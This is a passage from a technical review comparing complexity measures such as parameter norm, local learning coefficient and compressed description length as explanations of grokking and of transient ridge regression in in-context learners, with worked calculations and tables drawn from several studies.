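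Their procedure sorts the weights of each layer by value into four bins of equal size, then cuts the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks. Each distinct block adds its estimated complexity plus log₂ of the number of times it occurs. The estimates come from tables that record how often small, randomly chosen programs print each pattern. Ten copies of a block with an estimated complexity of 30 bits therefore add 33.3 bits to the total, compared with 300 for ten different blocks of the same complexity.

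The total stayed high during memorization, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and reached its minimum by step 100,000. The method itself makes this measure disagree with the norm, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number changes the norm but leaves every weight in its bin. Weight decay therefore can't lower the measure just by shrinking a layer evenly. It could still do so indirectly, by shrinking what remains of the random initialization until learned structure determines each weight's bin.

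This drop agrees with the fall in compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues found. Earlier in training the two measures differ, because compressed size peaked during memorization, while the block measure was already high at step 100. This is probably because coarse-graining removes the random initial pattern where the network does not use it, whereas binning keeps it. The disagreement is about how a barely trained network compares with a memorizing one, so it does not affect how the measures rank memorizing and generalizing networks.

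Zhang, Shen and colleagues also show an LLC proxy and a description length falling together, but the two necessarily do so because both are defined as multiples of the number of nonzero weights in their simplified model. The LLC proxy is half that number, and the description length is that number times a fixed number of bits. For p = 97, going from a full grid of p² weights to a diagonal of p weights therefore divides both by 97.

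Another problem is that the crossover formula in the same model, for a fixed remaining error, implies the reverse of what Zhang, Shen and colleagues describe. They describe a preference for memorizing when n is small and for generalizing when n is large. The formula gives the generalizing solution a free energy of nε + β·p·log n, where ε is its remaining error and β is the strength of the penalty, and gives the memorizing solution β·p²·log n. Because n grows faster than log n, the generalizing solution eventually has the higher free energy as n increases.

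### When generalization disappears again

The comparisons so far mostly follow a network into generalization. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin followed networks for up to 10 million steps, long enough for some of them to lose it. Their main network had three layers and learned from 1,000 MNIST images, with initial parameters eight times their usual size and no weight decay. Besides the norm, they tracked three measures from earlier work on grokking:

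- activation sparsity, the share of neuron activations below a threshold
- absolute weight entropy, −Σ|w| log|w| over the weights of a layer
- local circuit complexity, the change in the output probabilities when 10% of the weights are set to zero.

The last of these resembles flatness because it measures sensitivity to changes in the parameters. All three measures changed as the network fitted the training data and then generalized, but none clearly marked the later loss of test accuracy. Circuit complexity stayed nearly flat during this loss, apart from some noise at the end. Sparsity kept rising as before, so without a known threshold its value couldn't show which phase the network was in. The norm rose throughout.

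Prakash and Martin propose a different warning sign, the correlation trap. To detect traps, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix W, compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW divided by the number of rows, and look for any eigenvalues far above the range expected for random entries. Shuffling destroys every pattern in the matrix but keeps the size of each entry, so a trap mainly indicates a few extremely large weights. They found no traps in the two hidden layers until test accuracy fell, when the first layer had an average of 7.5. With a weight decay of 0.01, the first layer had two traps and accuracy fell only slightly.

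A variant with initial parameters four times their usual size gives the norm in each phase:

| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Parameter norm | Traps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalization | 73% | 49% | 17.5 | 0 |
| Generalization | 100% | 89% | 16.8 | 0 |
| Late loss | 100% | 62% | 27.6 | 4.6 |

In this variant, the norm does change with the late loss, although its standard deviation in that phase is large (8.4). The small drop from 17.5 to 16.8 is harder to interpret. Training accuracy averaged only 73% in the first phase, so the network had not memorized its training set for most of that phase, and the first two rows do not compare a memorizing solution with a generalizing one.

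It is also unclear whether the last two rows do so. Prakash and Martin describe the late drop in accuracy as a return to chance, but 62% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. They found first-layer weights that looked like individual digits, which they interpret as memorized prototypes. If that interpretation is right, the network did move back towards memorizing.

For addition modulo 113, by contrast, the transformer they analysed in detail still had 60% test accuracy after the late loss of generalization. The same six frequencies dominated its embeddings before, during and after generalization, and on average its logits still favoured the correct sum. The strongest periodic component of the rule was about seven times larger in the logits than at the peak of generalization. These measurements suggest that the network kept the rule but something else interfered with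 it. A complexity measure that does not register this change may therefore still separate memorizing from generalizing.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, re-examined the earlier MNIST experiment that setups like Prakash and Martin's are based on. They separated each network into an encoder, which turns the image into a representation, and a final linear layer, which reads out the label. They found that the unusual training setup first made the representation worse, and the representation's recovery then looked like delayed generalization. If the same happened in Prakash and Martin's runs, the early changes in their measures may reflect recovery from damage caused by the oversized initial weights.

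### Correlation along a run and selection between solutions

An accuracy-complexity explanation implies that training would have ended at a different solution if the solutions had been ranked differently by complexity. Measurements from a single training run can't show what would have happened under a different ranking.

In the worked pair, any path from the memorizing network to the generalizing network lowers the norm, the effective parameter count, the LLC and the description length. All four would correlate with test accuracy along that path even if only one of them had influenced training. They would also correlate if none had, and the network had learned the rule more slowly than it memorized. Finding that several measures fall together is therefore no stronger evidence for any one of them.

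Slow trends add to the problem. In all 14 runs with a substantial delay that Kataria tracked, the norm fell continuously between memorization and generalization. Recording it every 100 steps gives many data points, but they are mostly redundant because they all follow the same downward trend. Anything else that drifted in one direction would correlate strongly with the norm, and such drifts are common. On modular addition, permutation composition and a parity task, Chou and colleagues found that the representation improved gradually well before test accuracy rose, while the readout layer was still fitted to the training examples.

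Patterns that hold across many runs are better evidence, but they can also mislead. Truong and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold at a weight decay of 3. The time to generalize changed sevenfold, but the norm at generalization barely changed (48.9, 48.7 and 49.1). Their runs at a fixed norm showed that this value is not a threshold the network has to reach, even though its consistency suggests one.

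Comparing parts of one network at the same point in training removes training time as a common cause. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compared the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) of a two-layer language model of the kind that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They estimated each head's LLC by varying its weights while holding all the model's other weights fixed. In the second layer, heads with high LLCs had memorized many common word sequences, while those with low LLCs carried out simple procedures, such as matching brackets or repeating what had followed an earlier occurrence of the same word.

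This is direct evidence that the LLC separates memorized content from rules in a trained transformer, at least in rank order. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values, because the exact coefficients are unknown and a network in the middle of training may not be at a minimum. The estimates also depend on the data: two heads with nearly equal values on general text had clearly different values on computer code. But the heads handle different patterns within the same network and aren't alternative solutions to one task, so comparing them can't show that training tends toward solutions with a lower LLC.

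Testing for a preference requires an intervention that changes one measure while holding the others fixed, or a task on which two measures rank the available solutions differently, such as the sparse recovery problem of Notsawo and colleagues. The experiments that rewarded sharpness or applied sharpness-aware minimization changed flatness, but they also changed the networks' confidence. None of the studies that tracked the LLC through training manipulated it separately from the norm. Disagreements between the measures late in training can't substitute for such a test, because by then the network had already generalized or showed no sign of leaving a memorizing solution.

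## In-context learners, where the memorizing solution wins late

Transformers that learn regression tasks in context allow a cleaner comparison than networks that grok. Their memorizing and generalizing solutions both have explicit formulas, so we can calculate the loss gap between them. Because the losses differ, the condition for switching from the generalizing solution to the memorizing one depends directly on the amount of training. Two groups have explained this switch with different complexity measures. One estimated the local learning coefficients of trained networks, and the other compressed short programs that compute the two solutions.

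### Two predictors for one mixture of tasks

In Carroll and colleagues' version, a task is a vector t of eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each training sequence has 16 examples of a single task. Each example pairs a random eight-coordinate input x with a label y = t·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. The network predicts each label from the examples before it. All training sequences come from the same D task vectors.

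*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compares trained transformers with two ideal predictors for this problem. Both estimate t from the examples so far and use the estimate to predict the next label.

The memorizing predictor knows the D training vectors and averages them. The weight of vector t_i is proportional to

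exp(−E_i / (2σ²)),

where E_i is the total squared error of t_i on the examples so far. With σ² = 0.125, raising E_i by 1 makes the weight smaller by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which estimates t as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY.

The rows of X are the inputs so far, and Y contains their labels. The formula gives the best estimate when t can be any vector from the normal distribution. It does not involve the training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

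The memorizing predictor's advantage on the training mixture shrinks as D grows, though it never quite disappears. A rough calculation shows how quickly it shrinks. The label's signal has about 64 times the variance of the noise, so the first example gives about 3 bits of information. Identifying one of 64 tasks takes 6 bits, or about two examples, and identifying one of 32,768 takes 15 bits, or about five. Ridge regression needs about eight examples, because t has eight unknown coordinates. The two predictors therefore differ mainly near the start of a sequence. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that most of the variation between their finished networks came from the first five predictions.

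### Ridge regression as a passing stage

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on mixtures of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and one more on an unlimited supply of new tasks. Every run started from the same parameters and took 150,000 steps, with 1,024 fresh sequences per step and no weight decay. They measured the loss on new tasks, which is low for a network that behaves like ridge regression and high for one that relies on memorized tasks.

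| Task diversity D | Course of training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Directly to the memorizing predictor | 0 to 40 |
| 6 and 8 | Partly towards ridge, then memorizing | 1,360 to 1,860 |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge, then memorizing | 2,570 to 14,700 |
| 182 and 256 | Towards ridge, ending between the two | 24,900 to 29,700 |
| 362 and above | To ridge, without leaving it | 28,300 or later |

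Carroll and colleagues also recorded each network's outputs on 512 fixed sequences throughout training and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the outputs vary most. One of the two main directions separated ridge regression from the memorizing predictors. At intermediate D, the networks' paths curved towards ridge regression before turning to the memorizing predictor. Random drift can also produce turning points under this method, so they trusted the curves only because the turns happened when loss on new tasks was lowest.

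### The free-energy account

Their explanation uses the switch condition with λ log n as the complexity term. For ridge regression to be a temporary stage only at intermediate D, the memorizing solution must have the lower λ when there are few tasks and the higher λ when there are more. With many tasks, they expect the λ gap to be so large that training ends before the switch.

λ depends on a network's parameters, so a formula such as ridge regression has no λ of its own. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated λ by sampling around their trained networks. They used the networks trained on few tasks to stand in for the memorizing solution, and the network trained on endless tasks to stand in for ridge regression at every D. The estimate for the memorizing solution started below the ridge estimate, rose with D, and exceeded it at about the task diversities where transience begins. The ranking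 by LLC thus depends on the number of tasks to store, and it reverses roughly where the account requires.

But above D = 32, the memorizing estimate stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may only partly approximate the memorizing predictor. The sampler could also cause the plateau. Suppose a network stores each task's eight numbers in eight separate parameters. Shifting one parameter by δ raises the squared error by about δ² on that task's sequences, which make up 1/D of the data. The curvature in that direction is then 2/D, and all 8D parameters together add 4D to the exact λ.

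The sampler took 4,000 steps of size 0.00005, which is too few to explore directions this flat. With the other settings in the paper (nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and the first 2,500 steps discarded), the quadratic approximation gives:

| D | Exact contribution of the list to λ | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 22 |
| 32 | 128 | 34 |
| 128 | 512 | 37 |

The estimate levels off because the trace of the list's Hessian is 16 at every D, and a short sampling run measures something close to the trace. These numbers depend on the scale at which the network stores the vectors, so they show only that the sampler can produce a plateau. Still, in the paper's own checks, sampling had not settled for the finished low-D networks, which represent memorizing. If the estimates for those networks are too low, the memorizing solution becomes the more complex one at a smaller D than reported.

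LLC estimates during training only partly support the account. For some of the smaller intermediate values of D, the LLC rose sharply around when the network began to leave ridge regression. For the larger intermediate values, the rise was weak or absent, although the final estimate was still above the ridge value. Every network's LLC fell late in training, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could have hidden the change they were looking for.

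The account is weakest at high D. No network settled on the memorizing solution there, so Carroll and colleagues could not estimate its λ, and the large λ gap remains an assumption. The free-energy formula implies that the memorizing solution should eventually win at every finite D, provided the network can represent it. They consider four possible reasons why it did not: the networks were too small, training was too short, the networks lost their ability to change, or gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference. Smaller networks stopped memorizing at slightly lower D, so size seems to have some effect.

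### Compressed programs and a fitted formula

Wurgaft and colleagues avoided the problem of unreachable solutions by measuring the complexity of the ideal predictors themselves. They studied three kinds of task mixture:

- In linear regression, the two predictors are the ones described above.
- In balls and urns, each task is an urn with fixed proportions of ball types, and the network predicts the next ball. The memorizing predictor compares the draws so far with the D training urns. The generalizing one counts each type in the sequence and adds one to every count.
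- In classification, the network sees noisy items with binary labels and must label a noisy version of one of them. The memorizing predictor recalls labels from a list of D training items, and the generalizing one copies them from similar items in the sequence.

For each predictor, they took the Python code without comments, added any data it needed, such as the D task vectors, and compressed the result with four standard lossless compressors. The smallest compressed size in bits is their estimate K of the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity. The estimate excludes library code.

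The log-odds of the memorizing predictor M against the generalizing predictor G are then

γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β,

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the amount by which G's average loss exceeds M's. ΔK^β stands for log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β), so the exponent applies to each file size before the subtraction. The three constants α, β and γ are fitted, and this γ is unrelated to the sampler's.

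The power 1 − α reflects the diminishing returns of training. If the loss approaches its final value as N^(−α), the total improvement over N steps grows as N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues treat this total as the effective amount of evidence. With α = 0.5, four times as many steps provide twice the evidence.

The exponent β strongly affects the complexity penalty. Suppose both programs take 4,000 bits and each task the memorizing program stores adds 256 bits, or eight 32-bit numbers. With 64 tasks, K_M is 20,384 bits and K_G is 4,000. The penalties then differ by about 11,400 nats at β = 1 and by 55 nats at β = 0.5.

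The formula predicts that the network's output is an average of the two predictors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on 72 combinations of setting, network width, sequence length and task dimension. Each combination had 11 training runs, with D between 4 and 4,096. They fitted the three constants separately for each combination, using 80% of the pairs of N and D, and kept the rest for validation.

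| Setting | Agreement with the network's predictions | Correlation of posterior probability with the network's relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Mean R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Balls and urns | Mean rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Mean agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

The relative distance is 0 when the network's outputs match the generalizing predictor and 1 when they match the memorizing one. It was not used in the fit, so its close agreement with the posterior probability is a useful check. The fit needs only three constants, while fitting a separate weight for every pair of N and D would take more than 900 numbers for many of the combinations. But the validation points come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they probably test interpolation more than prediction.

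### How the switch time grows with task diversity

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the predicted switch time,

N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks raises the fraction in brackets, and the outer exponent, which is above 1, magnifies the increase. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the switch time would grow faster than linearly with D, and they found this in the balls and urns experiments. They lowered the learning rate during these runs and trained for 100,000 steps for D up to 128, 2 million steps for D = 256 and 10 million for D = 512. In the two longest runs, the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula predicted.

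Whether growth is faster than linear can depend on what replaces n in the template. In the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues, an eightfold increase in tasks, from D = 16 to D = 128, raised the step at which the networks began to depart from ridge regression 5.7-fold, which is slower than linear. But the learning rate was increasing linearly from zero throughout this period, so the accumulated learning rate grew as the square of the step number. Measured by accumulated learning rate, the rise was about 33-fold, which is faster than linear. Both figures are for the start of the departure, which comes before the midpoint that defines N*.

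The formula also implies that a network that still behaves like ridge regression may be undertrained. In linear regression with D = 256 and D = 512, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks kept approaching both predictors over 100,000 steps, and seemed to approach the memorizing one faster. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that networks above the threshold only move closer to ridge regression. The new measurements support undertraining as a reason memorizing did not appear, but they do not show that it eventually would. With a constant learning rate, some networks seemed to level off before they reached the memorizing predictor. Lowering the rate helped in one regression setup with 500 warm-up steps, but not with 5,000.

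### Which predictor is simpler when there are few tasks

At intermediate and high D, both measures rank the memorizing predictor as more complex, although this is an assumption for the LLC once D passes the threshold. They can disagree when D is small. At D = 1, the memorizing predictor is a fixed linear map that ignores the examples in the sequence. A network can implement it with eight numbers, whereas ridge regression requires the network to combine the examples and approximate a matrix inverse. The estimated LLC is accordingly lower for the memorizing solution when there are few tasks.

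Compressed size can produce the same ranking only if the generalizing program's code is longer than the memorizing program's by more than the size of the list. At 256 bits per task, ridge regression would need 256 bytes more code than the memorizing predictor for a crossing at 8 tasks, and 512 bytes more for a crossing at 16. That seems unlikely, since a single library call can invert the matrix and the library's own code isn't counted. Storing the vectors less precisely would bring the crossing closer to the LLC's. With 8 bits per number, a crossing at 8 to 16 tasks would take only 64 to 128 extra bytes of code.

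This mattered in three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items. The two predictors had almost the same loss at low D, so the formula's preference between them depended on the complexity term. The transformers behaved much like the memorizing predictor, but the compressed sizes were roughly equal, so the formula did not predict that preference. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing code by 5 in these conditions. The formula then fit well, although it still gave memorizing too little weight at some low values of D.

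They made this repair after seeing the result, and they present it as evidence of a limitation in their measure. It suggests that storing a few items is less complex for a transformer than a general copying operation, in line with the LLC ranking in regression. The good fit in linear regression is consistent with this. Memorizing has a much lower loss there when D is small, so the formula soon favours it even if the complexity ranking is wrong.

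### Dependence on the architecture

Wurgaft and colleagues note that the LLC depends on the architecture and so cannot be computed from an ideal predictor. In their view, this limits Carroll and colleagues to a qualitative analysis. The objection is sound in practice, because estimating the LLC requires a network that has already reached the solution, whereas anyone can compress the two programs before training and at any D.

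But the switch depends on the architecture. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers of their transformers, the networks memorized at higher task diversities. The compressed programs are the same at every width, so the fitted constants had to account for the change. The exponent β fell exponentially with width, which they interpret as a weaker complexity penalty in larger networks. A measure that doesn't depend on the network cannot predict this effect. The LLC allows for such an effect, but no one has shown that its estimates predict the shift.

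Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that some library operations may be easier for a transformer to implement than others. They call the simple relation they assume between program size and difficulty for the transformer a crucial limitation, and suggest improving it with architecture-dependent measures of effective parameters, such as the LLC. Compressed size is the more convenient measure for predicting a switch in a known architecture once β has been fitted. It is less useful for explaining why one solution is easier for a particular network to implement, because it leaves out how hard the program is to run on that network.

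### How much the fitted exponent can hide

Raising two file sizes to the same positive power β doesn't change which is larger, so the exponent cannot correct a wrong ranking. This is why the three classification conditions needed a separate factor of 5. The exponent can, however, hide an error in the size of the complexity gap.

The ablations suggest that this error is large. With β fixed at 1, the formula penalized complexity far more than the transformers did. Yet the theoretical argument works directly only at β = 1, because it rests on the coding theorem, which relates an object's probability to 2^(−K). Any other β is an empirical correction for the overhead of implementing a program in a transformer. Its effect also depends on the unit of measurement, because the formula has no separate coefficient on the complexity term to compensate. At β = 0.5, measuring files in bytes instead of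 bits would divide the penalty by about 2.8.

The correction also makes it harder to tell which complexity measure is responsible for the fit. Once the list takes up most of the file, K_M is roughly proportional to D, so K_M^β is roughly proportional to D^β. Several other measures would also be proportional to D, including the number of stored values, the squared norm of the task vectors and the exact λ of the list in the example above, and a similar correction would give each much the same shape. The good fit therefore supports a complexity penalty that grows roughly as a power of D, but does not single out compressed size.

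Removing α or γ also made the fit worse. Without α, the predicted switch to memorizing came much too early. This supports the idea that extra training has diminishing returns, but that idea concerns evidence, not complexity. Because α also affects how N* grows with D, it could absorb part of an error in the complexity term. A more direct test would keep all three constants and replace the compressed sizes with something cruder, such as D itself. If the fit remained as good, the compression step would add little.

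### Norm, flatness and effective parameters

Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues report the parameter norm, the Hessian or MacKay's count for these networks. Transient ridge regression appeared without weight decay, so it does not require an explicit penalty on the norm. The regularization result of Singh and colleagues suggests that the memorizing solution has a larger norm, but only in image classification. The norm also rose late in training in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformers, but this seems to have happened while the networks were still using the ridge solution, so it does not show whether the ridge or the memorizing solution has the larger norm.

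If each task in the stored list occupies eight parameters of its own, the list adds about 8D to the squared norm, and up to 8D to MacKay's count when the prior is weak. The list's Hessian has a trace of 16 at every D and a largest eigenvalue of 2/D. Lengthening the list should therefore raise the norm and the effective count, leave the trace unchanged and lower the largest eigenvalue, as storing more examples does in the memorizing network of the worked pair.

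These figures leave out the parameters that search the list, and the formula for ridge regression does not determine how complex its implementation in a transformer is. The task diversity at which each measure changes its ranking is therefore unknown. Computing the norm and the Hessian for fully trained networks like those of Carroll and colleagues would show where these changes occur. If the norm and the LLC changed their rankings at different values of D, networks trained at values in between would show which measure better predicts whether ridge regression appears first.

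## Which disagreements change the predicted switch

Many of the disagreements between the measures don't move the predicted switch. A switch occurs where the loss gap multiplied by the number of examples n equals the complexity gap. Replacing one measure with another can therefore change the prediction only by changing the complexity gap's sign, its size, or the rate at which it grows with n or the task diversity D.

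### Sign, growth and constant factors

When both solutions fit the training data perfectly, the loss gap is zero, so only the sign of the complexity gap determines whether a switch is predicted. Varma and colleagues showed this in a small simulation of two circuits. When the generalizing circuit had the larger norm and was also slower to learn, the test loss stayed high throughout training. A measure that ranks the two solutions in the wrong order therefore predicts permanent memorization for a network that groks, or grokking for one that never does.

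If a measure also ranks the better-fitting solution as the simpler one, it predicts no switch, which rules out a generalizing phase that later ends.

Such reversals may occur in practice. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, mentions one for the local learning coefficient (LLC) but doesn't show the result. On a sine-fitting task, a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower estimated LLC than a generalizing linear regression on sines and cosines. However, the two models have different architectures, so they aren't competing solutions within one network.

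| Disagreement about the complexity gap | Effect if both solutions fit equally well | Effect if one solution fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | The predicted winner changes | A switch appears or disappears |
| Same sign, different growth with n or D | None while the sign stays the same | The switch point scales differently with D or with the loss gap |
| Same sign and growth, different constant factor | None | The switch comes earlier or later, which a fitted weight can hide |

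The complexity gap in the equal-fit column can change sign as the dataset size n grows. In the circuit-efficiency account, the critical dataset size is the n at which this happens. Multiplying a measure by a constant doesn't change the critical size, because it scales both complexities equally. But two measures can give different critical sizes if they differ in how complex they rate one stored example relative to the whole rule, since rescaling can't remove that difference.

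### The worked pair with a larger rule network

This problem is hard to see in the base case because the generalizing network needs only four neurons, which gives it a large advantage on almost every measure. The comparison is closer when C = 10. The generalizing network then depends on ten coordinates and has 2^10 = 1,024 neurons, one for each sign pattern. The memorizing network still has one neuron per training example, and silent neurons pad the smaller network to the size of the larger one.

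Harwani gives a formula for the dataset size at which the generalizing network has the lower norm. The other figures below follow from the construction by the steps shown and do not appear in any published source.

**Norm.** At r = 1, a generalizing neuron has squared norm 10 + 81 + 1 = 92, so 1,024 of them have a total squared norm of 94,208. A memorizing neuron has squared norm 382. The generalizing network has the lower norm when n is at least 247, because 94,208/382 ≈ 246.6.

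The predicted switch changes if each neuron has the scale r that minimizes its norm. A neuron's squared norm is Ar² + 1/r², where A is 91 for the generalizing network and 381 for the memorizing one, so the minimum is 2√A, or 19.08 and 39.04 respectively. The two networks' norms are then equal at n = 1,024 × 19.08/39.04 = 500.4, and the generalizing network has the lower norm from n = 501. With 300 examples, the generalizing network has the lower norm at r = 1, but the memorizing one does after weight decay has adjusted the scales.

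The memorizing network has a local learning coefficient of λ = n/2, as before. In the generalizing network, examples that share a neuron can differ only in the ten irrelevant coordinates. The data can therefore determine at most 11 directions per neuron: one that changes all its outputs together and ten for the irrelevant weights. This caps the rank of the Hessian at 1,024 × 11 = 11,264 and λ at half that, 5,632.

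The cap has no effect until the neurons have about 11 examples each. With 1,000 examples, most working neurons have one or two, and nearly every example adds a new direction. Treating the number of examples per neuron as a Poisson variable gives these values:

| Training examples | λ, memorizing | λ, generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | about 2,495 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 4,600 |
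| 20,000 | 10,000 | about 5,600 |

For several thousand examples, λ log n is nearly the same for a network that has learned the rule and one that has stored the data. Which network is preferred then depends on the bounded remainder, which the leading-order formula drops. At n = 1,000 and α = 1, the curvature term of the Laplace approximation is 1,568 nats for the memorizing network and about 1,490 for the generalizing one, so it favours the generalizing network by about 80 nats.

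**Effective parameter count.** At equal r, MacKay's count is never lower for the memorizing network, because the two networks have the same trace and the memorizing network's evenly spread curvature gives the highest count for that trace. At n = 1,000, though, the difference is small, with 957 for the memorizing network and about 940 for the generalizing one.

Under description length, the predicted switch depends on whether the code includes the inputs. Describing the generalizing network takes 1,042 bits, of which 18 name ten of the 20 coordinates (there are 184,756 possible choices) and 1,024 give the output table. Describing the memorizing network takes 21 bits per example if the code includes the inputs, so the two descriptions are the same length at n = 49.6. If the receiver already has the inputs, each example takes one bit and the tie comes at n = 1,042.

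The last calculation describes the network as built, but the network's function is still x₁·x₂, which can be described in 12 bits. The longer description becomes necessary if the target is instead an arbitrary table over the ten coordinates, since most such tables have no description much shorter than 1,024 bits. Changing the target this way leaves the norms, the Hessians and the LLCs the same, because they don't depend on the signs of the output weights.

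| Measure at n = 1,000, r = 1 unless stated | Memorizing | Generalizing | Favours | Dataset size at which the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 382,000 | 94,208 | Generalizing | 247 |
| Squared norm, each neuron at its best scale | 39,038 | 19,537 | Generalizing | 501 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 22 | 22 | Neither | None |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.022 | about 0.08 | Memorizing | None |
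| MacKay's count, α = 1 | 957 | about 940 | Generalizing, narrowly | None |
| Local learning coefficient | 500 | 500 | Neither | Clear gap only near 10,000 |
| Description length, inputs included | 21,000 bits | 1,042 bits | Generalizing | 50 |
| Description length, labels only | 1,000 bits | 1,042 bits | Memorizing | 1,042 |

The measures that predict a critical dataset size put it between 50 and 1,042 examples. These predictions differ by a factor of about 20 because the measures disagree on how much complexity a memorized example adds relative to a rule neuron, so fitting the strength of the complexity penalty can't remove the difference. Measuring the critical size when the memorizing and generalizing networks fit the data equally well would therefore test the measures.

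The norm threshold compares two complete networks, but training could produce a third with a lower norm than either. With 1,000 random examples, about 38% of the 1,024 patterns never occur. The neurons for those patterns receive no gradient from the loss, so weight decay would erase them. This leaves a partial table that is right only on patterns that have occurred. It uses at most one neuron per example, and each neuron adds less to the norm than a memorizing one, so its norm is lower than the memorizing network's at every n.

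### When the losses differ

If one solution fits better, the switch point depends on the size of the complexity gap, but quite different measures can give almost the same switch point. For example, with a loss gap of 0.01 nats per example, a λ gap of 20 puts the switch where 0.01n = 20 log n, at about n = 19,800, while a fixed complexity gap of 200 nats puts it at n = 20,000.

The two agree because log 20,000 is 9.9, so 20 log n happens to be 198 nats there. A difference of 1% would be hard to detect. For comparison, when Kataria reran ten grokking configurations with five random seeds each, the time to generalize typically varied by about 8%. Changing the loss gap separates the two forms:

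| Loss gap (nats per example) | Switch with a λ gap of 20 | Switch with a fixed cost of 200 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,460 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 19,800 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 248,000 | 200,000 |

A third measure might add 0.01 nats for every stored example. The total at n = 20,000 is also 200 nats, but under this measure the two solutions tie at every n, so no switch occurs. Agreement at one dataset size is therefore weak evidence that two measures make the same prediction.

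Norm and LLC can also both contribute to one switch. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions. Its solutions represent the features as vectors, often arranged in a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one feature and has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, while a hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5.

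Their switch condition has three terms. Besides the loss and λ log n, it includes half the squared norm, which comes from a standard normal prior and is 2.75 nats higher for the hexagon. The equation

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

gives n = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different dataset sizes and found the change from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. Without the norm term, the equation would give about 445. The norm and the LLC agree on the sign here, so leaving out the norm changes only the date.

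The agreement also depends on a factor of two. Chen and colleagues state a likelihood under which the loss in nats is half the squared error, but their equation uses the full squared error. Halving the losses would move the prediction to about 1,317, so the agreement holds only if the sampler also used the full squared error.

In the fitted formula for in-context learning with α = 0.5, the switch time is proportional to the square of the complexity term, so it depends strongly on how that term grows with the number of tasks, D. If the loss gap stayed constant, eight times as many tasks would multiply the switch time by 64 if the complexity term were proportional to D, but only by 8 if it were proportional to √D. The loss gap also shrinks as D grows, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that the switch time can approach infinity when the two predictors become nearly identical.

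If the complexity term doubles, doubling γ, the fitted constant that multiplies the loss term, restores the original switch time. But doubling both terms also doubles the log-odds at every other time, so the change is more abrupt. For example, with a complexity term of 55 nats and α = 0.5, the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor rises from 10% to 90% while the number of steps grows by about 17%. With both terms doubled, the same rise takes about 8%. The width of the transition is therefore evidence about the absolute size of the complexity gap, even if the switch time is not.

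### Dataset size is not training time

Because the number of examples n is fixed during grokking, the free-energy formula predicts which solution has the higher posterior probability but not when the network will switch to it. Cullen and colleagues explicitly separate these questions in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, where the LLC ranks the solutions and the optimizer determines when the network moves between them.

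They still consider the Bayesian ranking relevant, because gradient descent with a constant step size and noisy batches can approximate sampling from a posterior. How far this approximation holds is uncertain. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent fit the Bayesian theory, and models late training with a diffusion equation instead.

Chen and colleagues write that switches of the posterior and changes during training are not necessarily related, and their toy model with polygons gives an example. The posterior had already switched from pentagon to hexagon at 600 to 700 examples, but they did not observe that change in their training runs, which used 1,000. They suggest that the change may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

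Some runs instead went from the pentagon to a variant that outputs the average value of the missing feature. This variant has a loss of 0.06180, λ = 8.5 and almost the same norm as the pentagon. At n = 1,000, its lower loss reduces the free energy by 6.9 nats and its higher λ adds 10.4, a net increase of about 3.5 nats. The variant would have a higher posterior probability than the pentagon only above about 1,590 examples. If the leading terms are accurate, training moved to a solution with a lower posterior probability than the pentagon and did not reach the hexagon, which had a higher posterior probability than both.

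Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some dataset size, though not necessarily the size used in training. The hypothesis is consistent with the move to the variant but doesn't predict when it happens.

In-context learning makes the effects of data and training time harder to separate. Wurgaft and colleagues train their networks on new sequences at every step, so their experiments can't show whether the number of examples or the number of steps causes the switch.

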